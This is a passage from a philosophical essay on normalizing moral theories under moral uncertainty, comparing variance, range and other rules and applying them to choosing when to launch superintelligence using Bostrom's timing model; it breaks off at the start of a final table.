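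Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously correct and that this argument alone doesn't establish variance normalization. They think the argument narrows the field, and it does, because a theory and its mirror image are equally far from indifference on every distance in the family. That rules out max-mean and mean-min. They also point out that straight-line distance is the only one in the family that treats all directions equally, so rotating the whole space changes no distances. This property is mathematically attractive, but its moral relevance is unclear. Fairness between options plausibly requires that swapping their labels make no difference, and every distance in the family meets that condition. A rotation, by contrast, replaces the values of single options with blends of the values of several.

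Some measures of spread outside this family also count as distances from indifference. A measure qualifies if it doubles when a theory's values double, stays the same when the sign of every value is reversed, and is never larger for the sum of two theories than the total of their separate spreads. The mean absolute difference meets all three conditions.

A theorem from voting theory might seem to fill the gap. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) wanted a neutral way to generate random voters with preferences over gambles, which required a measure of the distance between two sets of preferences. They imposed two conditions on this measure. Relabeling the options must not change any distance. And if Alice gradually comes to share Betty's preferences by the shortest path, she must never give up a judgment they shared at the start. They proved that with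 four or more options, only one Riemannian geometry (one that looks like ordinary geometry at small scales) meets both conditions. It places all possible preferences on a sphere, and they represent each by values that add up to 0 and whose squares add up to 1. For a fixed number of options, these are variance-normalized values multiplied by a constant.

But the restriction to Riemannian geometries excludes city-block distance by assumption. The theorem also concerns the distance between two sets of preferences, while a theory's say is supposed to depend on its distance from indifference. Durand and colleagues had to remove the indifferent preference from their space because no distance is consistent with including it. They warn that their representation can't be used to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's, so it would be a mistake to cite the theorem as a proof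 of variance normalization.

### The chance of changing the decision

The other way to measure say comes from the study of elections. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the outcome if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. With two candidates and two other voters, the others tie in 2 of 4 cases, so her power is 1/2. With four other voters, they tie in 6 of 16 cases, so her power is 3/8.

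Unlike voters, theories come with different credences. If every credence were a multiple of 1 per cent, we could treat each percentage point as one vote in an electorate of a hundred and require each vote to have the same power. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take this to the limit, where each vote is a vanishingly small slice of credence. They ask how likely a tiny extra slice of credence in a theory would be to change what a person does, if we know nothing about the rest of her moral views.

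Such a small slice of credence can change her choice only when two options are almost tied for first place. Suppose that A is better than B by a gap *g* on theory T, while B is slightly ahead on the rest of her views. Adding a slice *p* of credence in T reverses the order if B's lead is less than about *p* × *g*. If all small leads are about equally likely, the probability of a reversal is proportional to *g*.

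Adding this up over all pairs of options gives a total proportional to the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between two options. So if equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, the right rule equalizes the mean absolute difference, and variance normalization is wrong.

### The gain from changing the decision

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that the chance of changing the decision leaves out an important factor, which is how much is at stake. According to utilitarianism, a decision about whether a million people die matters much more than one about whether to prick someone with a pin. Standard measures of voting power ignore such differences because ballots don't usually show how strongly people feel. The theories at issue here specify how much better one option is than another, so we can take the stakes into account.

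The probability that a small amount of credence in T reverses the order of A and B is proportional to the gap *g* between them, and the gain from a reversal, according to T, is also *g*. The expected gain is therefore proportional to *g*². For *n* options, the squared gaps over all pairs add up to *n*² times the variance, so equalizing the expected gain across theories means equalizing their variance.

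The five policies form ten pairs, which show how the two readings of voting power come apart.

| | Totalism | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between pairs | 10 (four pairs), 0 (six pairs) | 1 (four pairs), 2 (three), 3 (two), 4 (one) |
| Average gap | 4 | 2 |
| Average squared gap | 40 | 5 |
| Average gap after variance normalization | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average squared gap after variance normalization | 2.5 | 2.5 |

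After variance normalization, an increase in credence in totalism changes the decision only 71 per cent as often as an equal increase in credence in the person-affecting view. But the average gain when it does so is 41 per cent larger, and the two differences cancel. Totalism's ranking of the options here depends only on whether humanity survives, so it makes sense for credence in it to change fewer decisions, with larger gains. Someone who thinks that theories with equal credence should determine equally many decisions will disagree, and would use the mean absolute difference instead.

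Measuring an expected gain also requires a common scale, which the rule is supposed to provide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond by requiring that gains be measured on the same scale used to choose between options. Multiplying a theory's values by *k* then makes it decisive *k* times as often and makes each gain *k* times as large, so its expected gain is multiplied by *k*². Only one positive value of *k* brings the expected gain to any given level, so the requirement is enough to determine how the theory should be scaled.

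This requirement affects the result. If we measured each gain as a share of the theory's range but chose between options on a different scale, each theory's multiplier would be its range divided by its variance, and the credence needed for B would be 24 per cent instead of 22. But it would be odd to use one scale for choosing and another for checking whether the choices were fair, so this premise seems reasonable.

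### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper's appendix proves both results. It uses one probability distribution over the decisions a person might face and another over the normalized moral views she might hold. It makes five assumptions:

- For any decision, the distribution of her possible views is smooth, with no lumps at particular values.
- The chance that a slice of credence changes the decision, divided by the size of the slice, stays within a limit that has a finite average over decisions.
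- The distribution of views is symmetric between options, so that swapping labels changes no probability.
- The distribution of views gives positive density to almost every possible assignment of values.
- The probability that an option is available doesn't depend on which other options are available.

On these assumptions, a rule gives every non-indifferent theory the same chance of changing the decision if and only if it equalizes the mean absolute difference. It gives every such theory the same expected gain, in normalized units, if and only if it equalizes the variance.

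To see how the proof works, let *S* be the rest of her views and let *F* be the cumulative distribution of *S*(A) − *S*(B), so that *F*(*z*) is the probability that A's lead over B is below *z*. Suppose that A is better than B by *g* on theory T. Adding a slice *p* of credence in T moves A ahead of B if B's lead was smaller than *pg*/(1 − *p*), which has probability

*F*(0) − *F*(−*pg*/(1 − *p*)).

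For small *p*, this is approximately *F*′(0) × *pg*, where *F*′(0) is the probability density at an exact tie. Smoothness guarantees that this density exists, and the positive-density assumption guarantees that it isn't zero. By symmetry, it is the same for every pair of options in a decision of a given size, so it factors out of the sum over pairs and leaves the sum of the gaps. Multiplying each reversal by the gain *g* gives the sum of the squared gaps instead. Only pairs that include the leading option can change the decision, but by symmetry every option is equally likely to lead.

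The final step averages over decisions. Assuming independence, the proof weights each pair by the probability that A is available times the probability that B is available. It also treats the number of options as unrelated to which options they are, but this doesn't follow, because a decision that includes both A and B has more options, on average, than one picked without that condition. The error is small if each option is rarely available, and it doesn't arise for a single fixed list of options.

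The independence assumption is a more serious problem in practice. A one-year pause in AI development and a two-year pause tend to be options in the same decision, and what to have for lunch is usually a separate decision. Suppose a theory rates all the options in one decision as wonderful and all the options in another as terrible, with little difference within either. Its variance across all the options is large, even though the theory implies that what anyone chooses hardly matters. Without independence, the argument supports using the average spread within decisions, with weights that depend on each decision's size, rather than the variance of all options pooled together.

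### When the competing theories are known

Political scientists have argued for decades about similar assumptions in the study of elections. If all votes are equally likely, the probability that one vote decides an election with *n* voters is proportional to 1/√*n*. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this on American and European elections and rejected it. They found the probability is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so the standard measure greatly overstates the power of voters in large electorates relative to those in small ones.

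*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) reports a common defence of the standard measure of voting power, which is that it is meant to reflect voters' freedom to vote however they like, not how they actually vote. Actual voting power would have to be worked out from past results, and it is hard to see how anyone could design a voting system around it. In 2003 the economist Max Albert attacked the reasoning behind the measure, including the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Dan Felsenthal, Dennis Leech and Moshé Machover replied in *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*.

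The defence is quite good for a constitution, which has to work for parties that don't exist yet. It is weaker for someone who already knows that her uncertainty about the pace of AI is mostly between totalism and a person-affecting view. Suppose she divides all her credence between these two theories and must choose among the five policies. Totalism scores B, C, D and E equally, and the person-affecting view prefers B to the other three, so unless she is certain of totalism, her choice is between A and B. But nine of the ten pairs of policies involve C, D or E, and under variance normalization those pairs help determine how much each theory counts.

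Suppose that she doesn't know where her credence will settle and considers every split between the two theories equally likely. If B requires a credence in totalism above *t*, an extra slice of credence in totalism changes her decision with a probability proportional to 1 − *t*, and an equal slice of credence in the person-affecting view does so with a probability proportional to *t*. The two theories therefore have equal voting power only if *t* is 50 per cent. Equalizing the expected gain in normalized units also gives 50 per cent. Variance normalization gives 22 per cent, so it favours totalism considerably on this understanding of equal say.

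A rule Armstrong proposes in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* also gives 50 per cent. He was dissatisfied with max-mean, partly because a random policy includes options that no theory would recommend. He replaces the random policy with a random dictator, which picks a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and does what is best on that theory. The rule equalizes the gap between each theory's best outcome and its expected outcome under the random dictator. If the totalist dictator chooses B, this gap is 10 × (1 − *c*) for totalism and *c* for the person-affecting view, where *c* is the credence in totalism.

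Armstrong acknowledges the drawback that this rule counts the more credible theory twice. The random dictator is more likely to follow that theory, so its gap is smaller and the rule scales the theory up. Its higher credence then increases its weight again. At 60 per cent credence in totalism and 40 per cent in the person-affecting view, totalism's loss from A counts 2.25 times as much as the person-affecting view's loss from B, instead of 1.5 times. Armstrong isn't sure how serious this is, but it seems hard to reconcile with the idea that each unit of credence should have the same influence.

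Bargaining theory avoids the choice of a statistic. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Doubling one theory's numbers doubles every product, so the best outcome stays the same and no exchange rate is needed. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromises between agents with different values, favours this solution, under which no party does worse than it would without a compromise. But the result depends on what would happen without an agreement, and it is not obvious what having no agreement means for two theories that one person is weighing.

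Defenders of variance normalization can reply that the comparison between two theories shouldn't depend on which other theories a person finds credible. Variance normalization has this advantage, but it lets irrelevant options matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman start with a standard trolley problem, in which an agent can switch a runaway trolley to another track, and add a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people. The agent never chooses doomsday, but the new option increases the variance of utilitarianism more than that of a rule-based theory. Utilitarianism therefore has less influence on the remaining choice, and in many cases the agent no longer switches the trolley.

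These arguments therefore only partly answer the objection from arbitrariness. Neither supports max-mean or mean-min, the rules that Sen and Sepielli suggested, so the choice of statistic isn't entirely arbitrary. Both can support variance normalization, but with other premises both can also support the mean absolute difference. The voting-power argument based on expected gains is a fairly strong reason to prefer variance normalization for someone who knows nothing about which theories and options she will face, but a much weaker one for someone who knows she is choosing between totalism and a person-affecting view.

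## AI delay when only the available options are compared

A narrow rule calculates its statistic from the options in the current decision, while a broad rule uses all the decisions a person might face. The five-policy calculations and Lockhart's principle of equity are both narrow. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for broad rules but grants that narrow ones are much easier to use. With a narrow rule, a person only has to know how an option compares with the others available, not where it falls among all possible options.

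The five policies had invented scores. For a person-affecting view of AI delay, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* offers a way to calculate them.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Someone with 40 years left to live gains from a launch if her chance of surviving it, multiplied by the 1,400 years she could then expect to live, exceeds 40 years. The break-even risk of death is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. It rises to 98.6 per cent if life after the launch would also be twice as good, and falls to 33 per cent if AI-driven medicine would add only 20 years to people's lives.

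The risk here is that AI kills everyone. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not, so living people could accept an even higher probability of misalignment. The same reasoning would not work for a totalist, because an AI that spared everyone now alive might still deprive humanity of the rest of its future.

The 97 per cent figure also says nothing about waiting, because the only alternative to launching now is never launching. To compare launch dates, Bostrom assumes that people face a constant annual risk of death of 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one. If *P*(*t*) is the probability that a launch after *t* years kills everyone, the average living person can expect to live for

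*E*(*t*) = 40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *P*(*t*))

more years. The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. In the second, e^(−*t*/40) is her chance of still being alive when it happens.

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile when *P* falls each year by more than (1 − *P*)/40 − 1/1,400. At a 20 per cent risk, the threshold is 1.9 percentage points a year. It is this high because she has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year of waiting, and if she died she would lose an 80 per cent chance of a very long life.

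Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. The table gives some of the resulting optimal delays.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
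| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the delays are under ten years. When progress is fast, a short wait removes most of the risk, and when it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

These results depend on how much people value years in the distant future. If they discount future years at 3 per cent a year, the best delay at a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. At a 50 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress, it rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, both delays fall to zero. If people also care less about each extra year the longer they live, the delays become 1.1 and 4.4 years.

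Bostrom's fuller version separates the time spent developing superintelligence from a deliberate pause before using it. Researchers probably learn most about safety just after they have the real system to study. In many scenarios the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly, sometimes faster than the default, and then pause for a few months or years. If developers can also run informative safety tests, they do better to let the launch date depend on the results than to fix it in advance, launching earlier if the system keeps passing. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally shortens the best delay.

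Bostrom does not treat any of this as a policy recommendation, partly because nobody controls the launch date and a badly designed pause could backfire. The model's restriction to existing people is contentious. Haggstrom objects to it in *Full speed ahead!*, and also objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss whether people would consent to the risk. But the restriction makes the model well suited to representing a person-affecting view in a calculation that also includes totalism.

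### With only two options

Suppose someone must choose between launching now, with a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and launching in 50 years, with a 2 per cent risk. Each theory has a single gap in value between the two options, and every narrow rule rescales that gap to the same size. The theories then differ only in which option they favour, so she follows the one she finds more credible. An appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that this holds for every narrow statistical rule. With more than two theories, she adds up the credences on each side and chooses the option with the larger total.

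Under an equal-say rule that compares only the available options, a decision-maker choosing between launching AI now and waiting will wait if her credence in totalism is 51 per cent and launch if it is 49 per cent. She would do the same if 50 years of safety research lowered the risk only from 20 per cent to 19.9 per cent. In two-option decisions, such a rule amounts to choosing the option most likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues reject that approach because it ignores how much is at stake.

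*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes a similar result for Nash voting, which treats each theory as a voter with a budget of votes to use tactically. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence determined the choice however many people were on the track. Under the paper's form of variance normalization, the choice did depend on the number of people. But that method averaged the variance over many trolley problems with one to ten people at risk, so it is partly a broad rule.

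Narrow rules can also produce cyclic choices between pairs of options, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization can prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse according to every theory.

### Three launch dates

With three options, a compromise becomes possible. No published calculation appears to apply equal-say rules to AI delay, so the examples here combine Bostrom's formula with invented risks. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent if AI launches now, 15 per cent if it launches after 5 years and 2 per cent if it launches after 50 years.

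| | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction at launch | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| Chance of living to see the launch | 100% | 88% | 29% |
| Person-affecting value (expected life-years) | 1,120 | 1,055 | 422 |
| Totalist value (chance of avoiding extinction) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The totalist values leave out both the 50 lost years and the deaths of people now alive, since these are tiny compared with a future that could last millions of years. The person-affecting view favours launching now, because the risk falls by only one percentage point a year over the first five years, about half the rate that would justify waiting.

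The next table rescales these values. The variance rows give each option's distance from the theory's mean, in standard deviations.

| | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, person-affecting | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Range, totalism | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| **Range, equal credence** | 0.50 | **0.59** | 0.50 |
| Variance, person-affecting | 0.81 | 0.60 | −1.41 |
| Variance, totalism | −1.01 | −0.35 | 1.36 |
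| **Variance, equal credence** | −0.10 | **0.12** | −0.02 |

Both rules favour the 5-year delay. Living people lose only 9 per cent of the difference between their best and worst options, and the delay achieves 28 per cent of the largest possible gain in safety. It is the best choice for anyone whose credence in the person-affecting view is between 44 and 75 per cent under range normalization, or between 46 and 76 per cent under variance normalization. Under either rule, someone with lower credence should wait 50 years, and someone with higher credence should launch now.

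A fixed exchange rate between the theories would give a very different answer. Suppose a year of life has the same value on both theories, eight billion people are alive, and the future holds the 70 trillion century-long lives in Greaves and Ord's example. If we waited 50 years instead of 5, living people would lose about 5 trillion years of life and future people would gain an expected 910 trillion. Anyone with more than about 0.6 per cent credence in totalism should then wait 50 years, whereas the two equal-say rules require more than 54 to 56 per cent.

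Whether the theories disagree also depends on progress in ordinary medicine. Bostrom observes that if ageing slowed dramatically even without superintelligence, a 50-year wait would harm people alive today far less. If everyone's annual risk of death fell by nine-tenths today, the life expectancy of people now alive would be about 1,258 years with a 50-year delay and 1,120 with an immediate launch. Both theories would then favour waiting 50 years, so the exchange rate between them would not matter.

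### Adding an option that nobody would choose

Another option is never to launch, which gives living people an expected 40 more years. Its totalist value depends on whether humanity could have a great future without superintelligence. Never launching might be worth almost nothing compared with a successful launch if superintelligence is essential for settling space and protecting civilization, or 0.9 times as much as a successful launch if people could do nearly as well without it.

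On either assumption, never launching is worse than waiting 50 years according to both theories. Someone unsure only between these theories would therefore never choose it, whatever her credences. Yet including never launching among the options changes which other option she chooses. The table shows the combined scores at equal credence.

| | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 50 years | Never launch |
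|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never launching worth 0 on totalism** | | | | |
| Range | **0.908** | 0.904 | 0.677 | 0 |
| Variance | **0.697** | 0.690 | 0.154 | −1.542 |
| **Never launching worth 0.9 on totalism** | | | | |
| Range | 0.500 | 0.609 | **0.677** | 0.278 |
| Variance | −0.108 | 0.196 | **0.469** | −0.557 |

If never launching is worth 0, both rules switch narrowly from the 5-year delay to launching now. If it is worth 0.9, both switch to the 50-year delay, by a wider margin.

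This happens because the new option stretches the two scales by different amounts. At a value of 0, it widens the totalist range from 0.18 to 0.98, more than five times its original size, while the person-affecting range grows only from 698 to 1,080 years. Most of totalism's scale now covers the difference between launching at some point and never launching, so the differences between launch dates count for much less. At a value of 0.9, the new option lies inside the old totalist range and stretches only the person-affecting scale. The 5-year delay remains best for a wide band of values in between, roughly 0.15 to 0.76 under range normalization and 0.09 to 0.73 under variance normalization.

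Adding the option also changes the results under the other four rules. The table gives the range of credences in the person-affecting view for which the 5-year delay is best.

| Rule | Three launch dates | Never launching added at 0 | Never launching added at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 44–75% | 18–46% | 55–82% |
| Variance | 46–76% | 19–47% | 58–84% |
| Mean absolute difference | 44–75% | 21–50% | 57–83% |
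| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 44–75% | 25–56% | 60–85% |
| Max-mean | 34–65% | 23–52% | 49–78% |
| Mean-min | 54–82% | 16–42% | 61–85% |

At equal credence, max-mean favours the 5-year delay in all three columns, and the median rule does so in the first two. But changing the list of options moves both limits by at least 26 percentage points under any given rule, while changing the rule moves either limit by at most about 20 points for any given list. Someone applying a narrow rule to AI delay should therefore take more care over which options to list than over which statistic to equalize.

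This gives considerable power to whoever writes the list of options. An adviser who wants an early launch might get one by adding a permanent ban to the list and arguing that it would be a catastrophe for future generations.

One possible repair is to delete any option that is worse than some other option on every theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* considers this for its "doomsday" action and finds that it doesn't solve the general problem, because a third theory that favours doomsday would bring the action back even at very low credence. The same can happen here. Suppose someone has 49.5 per cent credence in each of the two theories and 1 per cent in a theory that forbids launching superintelligence and treats all launch dates as equally wrong. Never launching is best on that third theory, so she can't delete it. If never launching is worth 0 on totalism, she launches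 now under both range and variance normalization, whereas without the third theory she would have waited 5 years.

The paper connects the problem to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Ideally, a voting method would never pick an option when there is another that every voter prefers, and adding an option would never make it switch between the existing ones. Arrow proved that a method that doesn't use chance can meet both conditions only if a single voter dictates the result. Variance normalization meets the first condition but not the second. A fixed exchange rate between theories can meet both because it uses information that Arrow's framework leaves out about how the theories compare. But with a fixed rate, a large enough future brings back swamping. A narrow rule avoids swamping because its exchange rate changes with the options, which also makes its result depend on which options are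 listed.

A defender might reply that the list isn't arbitrary, since it should contain every option that is really possible. Never launching may well be one of them, since a temporary moratorium could become permanent, as Bostrom warns. That is a good reason to consider it, but it is hard to see why an option she has considered and rejected on every theory should affect how she compares the remaining three.

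### Near-copies and finer lists

Real lists of options contain many near-copies. A delay of 50 years and one day is almost the same as a delay of 50 years, and a government could carry out either in several ways. Suppose the list contains ten extra versions of the 50-year delay, each with the same values as the original.

Adding duplicate options doesn't affect range normalization, as in Armstrong's duplicate test. It barely affects variance normalization if the list contains only the three launch dates. The lowest person-affecting credence at which the 5-year delay is best rises from 46 to 47 per cent, because the copies change the spread of values under both theories by similar proportions. The copies have a large effect on max-mean and mean-min. At equal credence, the best option under max-mean changes from the 5-year delay to the 50-year delay, and under mean-min it changes from the 50-year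 delay to launching now.

Variance normalization is less stable when the list also includes never launching, with a totalist value of 0.9. At equal credence, it recommends waiting 50 years if the 50-year delay is listed once, but only 5 years if six or more extra copies of that delay are added, even though it is totalism's favourite option. The 50-year delay is at the top of the totalist scale but well inside the person-affecting one, which runs from 40 to 1,120 years. Ten copies therefore reduce the person-affecting standard deviation by 41 per cent and the totalist one by only 15 per cent. Dividing by these smaller standard deviations increases both theories' influence, but the person-affecting view's more.

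MacAskill and colleagues accept that this would be a serious objection if every item on a list counted equally. They instead give each option a weight, called a measure, and use the weights when calculating the mean and variance. Splitting an option then splits its weight. If the eleven versions of the 50-year delay share the original's weight, the results do not change.

This deals with copies, but someone still has to choose the weights. In the four-option list where never launching is worth 0 on totalism, variance normalization recommends launching now if each option gets 25 per cent of the weight. If never launching gets less than about 14 per cent and the three launch dates share the rest equally, the 5-year delay is best again. Range normalization can't use weights in this way, because an option with any weight at all can set the maximum or minimum.

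When the options are launch dates, we must also choose how finely to divide time. Suppose the options are to launch now or after any whole number of years up to 50, and the risk falls by 4.5 per cent of its current level each year, from 20 per cent now to 2 per cent after 50 years. (The risk after 5 years is then 15.9 per cent, slightly higher than before.) The table shows the best delay at equal credence, with equal weight on every option.

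| Options | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every year from 0 to 50 | 17 years | 19 years |
| Never launching added at 0 | none | 1 year |
| Never launching added at 0.9 | 30 years | about 22 years |

The best delay is now much longer than 5 years, partly because the first list had no options between 5 and 50 years. That is a good reason for the choice to change, since a 17-year delay is a better compromise under both rules than a delay of 5 or 50 years.

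The effect of adding the option of never launching is harder to justify. It still moves the recommendation by 13 to 17 years under range normalization. Under variance normalization, it shortens the delay by 18 years at a value of 0 but lengthens it by only about 3 at a value of 0.9. One new option out of 52 has little effect on a variance unless it is far from the others, as never launching is under totalism at a value of 0.

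### A theory with little at stake

If safety research were nearly useless, the risk of extinction for the three launch dates in the earlier example would be 20 per cent now, 19.95 per cent after 5 years and 19.82 per cent after 50 years. The totalist gaps would be a hundredth of their earlier size but in the same proportions, so their rescaled values would be exactly the same. Living people could expect 1,120, 994 and 350 years respectively.

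At equal credence, both rules still recommend the 5-year delay. The average living person now loses 126 years of expected life from it, about twice as much as before, and the risk falls by one-twentieth of a percentage point. A totalist might still accept that tradeoff, because even a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving humanity's future could outweigh the loss to people now alive, but both rules would recommend the same delay if the reduction were a thousand or a million times smaller. Totalism would stop affecting the result only if the risk didn't fall at all, because the three dates would then be equally good by its standard. Both rules would then recommend launching now.

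Under a narrow rule, a theory on which the available options are almost equally good has as much say as one on which the choice matters a great deal. This favors the person-affecting view when living people have only a few days of life at stake but the future of humanity depends on the outcome.

A narrow rule also discards information about how important one decision is relative to another by a theory's own standards. This is a problem even if, as some philosophers might think, nothing can make a decision more important on one theory than on another. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats this loss of information as an even stronger reason to reject narrow rules than their circular recommendations. The paper's example is a decision about whether to lie, which might matter little for a utilitarian and a great deal for a Kantian. A rule can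 represent that difference only if it takes account of what is at stake on each theory in other decisions.

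## AI delay when all possible decisions are compared

A broad rule sets one scale from all the decisions a person might face and applies it to each. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord calculate a statistic such as the variance within each possible decision, then average it over decisions, giving more weight to those the person is more likely to face. Under a given theory, some decisions can then matter more than others, as long as every theory has the same average variance.

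Sepielli suggested another kind of broad rule, which pools all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it, partly because on many theories an option's choice-worthiness depends on what else is available. For example, saving one person may be fine if the agent can do no more, but wrong if she could just as easily have saved two.

In their book with Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord instead tentatively prefer narrow rules, partly because these are easier to use. They add that if two theories are truly incomparable, there is no fact about whether a decision matters more on one than on the other, so a narrow rule gets no such fact wrong, though it still does not account for which decisions matter most on a single theory. On ease of use, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing which choices are correct, not giving people a procedure. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse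 and MacAskill (2025) also want a method that keeps the same scale in every decision.

### When totalism prevails

Suppose a decision has two options, and totalism favours one while a person-affecting view favours the other. Call the gap between the two options on a theory its stake in that decision. A broad rule divides each stake by the theory's typical stake, so the option that totalism favours has the higher expected value when

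credence in totalism × totalist stake ÷ typical totalist stake

is greater than

credence in the person-affecting view × person-affecting stake ÷ typical person-affecting stake.

Under variance normalization, the typical stake is a root mean square. If the stake in a decision is *s*, each option lies *s*/2 from the mean, so the variance is *s*²/4. Averaging this over decisions and taking the square root gives half of √(average of *s*²). The half appears on both sides of the test and cancels, leaving √(average of *s*²).

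At equal credence, the choice therefore depends on which theory assigns this decision higher stakes relative to the stakes it assigns to other decisions. The absolute size of the future at stake no longer matters, only its size relative to what is at stake in other decisions.

### A cap on swamping

An invented model shows how much this changes. Suppose every decision has two options, and 9,999 out of 10,000 decisions are ordinary, with a stake of 1 on both views. The remaining one affects the long-term future. Its stake is still 1 on the person-affecting view but a much larger number, *S*, on totalism. The typical totalist stake is then √(0.9999 + 0.0001 × *S*²).

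For someone unsure only between these two views, the last two columns of the table give the credence in totalism above which totalism determines the long-term choice.

| Totalist stake | Typical totalist stake | Stake after scaling | Credence needed, variance normalization | Credence needed, no scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.005 | 9.95 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 99 | 1.41 | 70 | 1.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10.05 | 99.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
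| 10 billion | 100 million | 100 | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

A stake of 99, the ratio in Greaves and Ord's extinction example, shrinks only to about 70. A stake of 10 billion shrinks to 100, and no stake can exceed that after scaling. Variance normalization therefore does little to reduce moderate swamping but limits extreme swamping.

For any theory, the formula limits the scaled stake. If decisions with a stake of *S* make up a share *q* of all decisions, they add *qS*² to the average squared stake, and the other decisions cannot reduce it. The typical stake is therefore at least √*q* × *S*, so the scaled stake is at most 1/√*q*. In the model, *q* is 1 in 10,000, so the limit is 100. Totalism has more influence over each long-term decision when such decisions are rarer. The limit would be 10 if one decision in a hundred affected the long-term future, and 1,000 if one in a million did.

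Totalism loses influence in decisions that don't affect the long-term future. With a totalist stake of 10 billion in long-term decisions, an ordinary stake of 1 shrinks to a hundred-millionth. Suppose a health service must choose between fertility treatment, which would create happy people, and pain relief for existing patients, with no effect on the long-term future. Someone 99.9999 per cent sure of totalism would still have to follow the person-affecting view. This is a strange way to treat someone who is almost certain that the fertility treatment is better, though a totalist might not mind much, since such choices are trivial next to the survival of humanity.

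The cap also depends on the choice of statistic. When there are only two options, all narrow rules agree, but broad rules do not. In a two-option decision, the range, the mean absolute difference and the other alternatives to variance are all proportional to the stake, so a broad version of any of them averages the stakes rather than their squares. The cap is then 1/*q*, or 10,000 in the model, and totalism needs a credence of only about 0.01 per cent. Averaging standard deviations also gives 10,000. Normalizing by the standard deviation gives the same results as normalizing by the variance only if one averages the variances before taking the square root, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the two give exactly the same results.

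A range rule could also equalize the largest stake that each theory assigns to any decision. In the model, the long-term decision would then have a scaled stake of 1 on both views, and the decision-maker would follow whichever view she found more credible. The choice of statistic mattered fairly little for the narrow calculations about launch dates, but here it changes the credence that totalism needs from 50 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

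### When AI is exceptional on both views

The model assumes that the long-term decision is an ordinary one for people now alive. That might be true of spending slightly more on asteroid detection, but not of AI if superintelligence could extend lives by centuries. Suppose the AI decision is the one in 10,000 and its person-affecting stake is 1,000 times an ordinary stake. The typical person-affecting stake rises to √(0.9999 + 0.0001 × 1,000²), or 10.05, and dividing by this gives the AI decision a scaled stake of 99.5. Even if the totalist stake is 10 billion, it is only 100 after scaling. The two views therefore have almost equal influence, and totalism needs a credence of about 50 per cent to prevail.

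A factor of 1,000 is reasonable. In the earlier example of three launch dates, based on Bostrom's formula, launching now rather than waiting 50 years gives the average living person 698 more expected years of life. If an ordinary decision changes her life expectancy by one year, the person-affecting stake is 698 and its scaled value is 99. Few policies change everyone's life expectancy by a full year, so the true ratio could be much higher.

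A narrow rule gives a similar result, since it also favours the more credible view when there are two options. Unlike a narrow rule, a broad rule keeps its scale when the options change. In that example, waiting 50 years lowers the risk of extinction from 20 to 2 per cent. If this choice has a scaled stake of 100 on totalism and 99 on the person-affecting view, then one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about 39 years of life for each living person, in this and every other decision.

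A fixed value per percentage point solves two problems with narrow rules. First, adding the option of never launching no longer changes the choice among the other three options. At equal credence, the 5-year delay is best either way. Second, the broad rule takes into account how much a delay reduces the risk. When safety research was nearly useless, a 5-year delay lowered the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, but under the narrow rules she would still wait 5 years at equal credence. On the broad scale, that reduction is worth about 2 years of life per person and the delay loses 126, so she launches now unless her credence in totalism is above 98 per cent.

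The same scale also applies to a single year of delay. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent, waiting a year would reduce the average living person's life expectancy by about 27 years. The table shows how many percentage points a one-year delay must take off the risk to be worthwhile. The last column uses the fixed exchange rate from the earlier example, with 70 trillion future lives of a hundred years each and eight billion people alive today.

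| Credence in totalism | Broad variance normalization | Fixed exchange rate |
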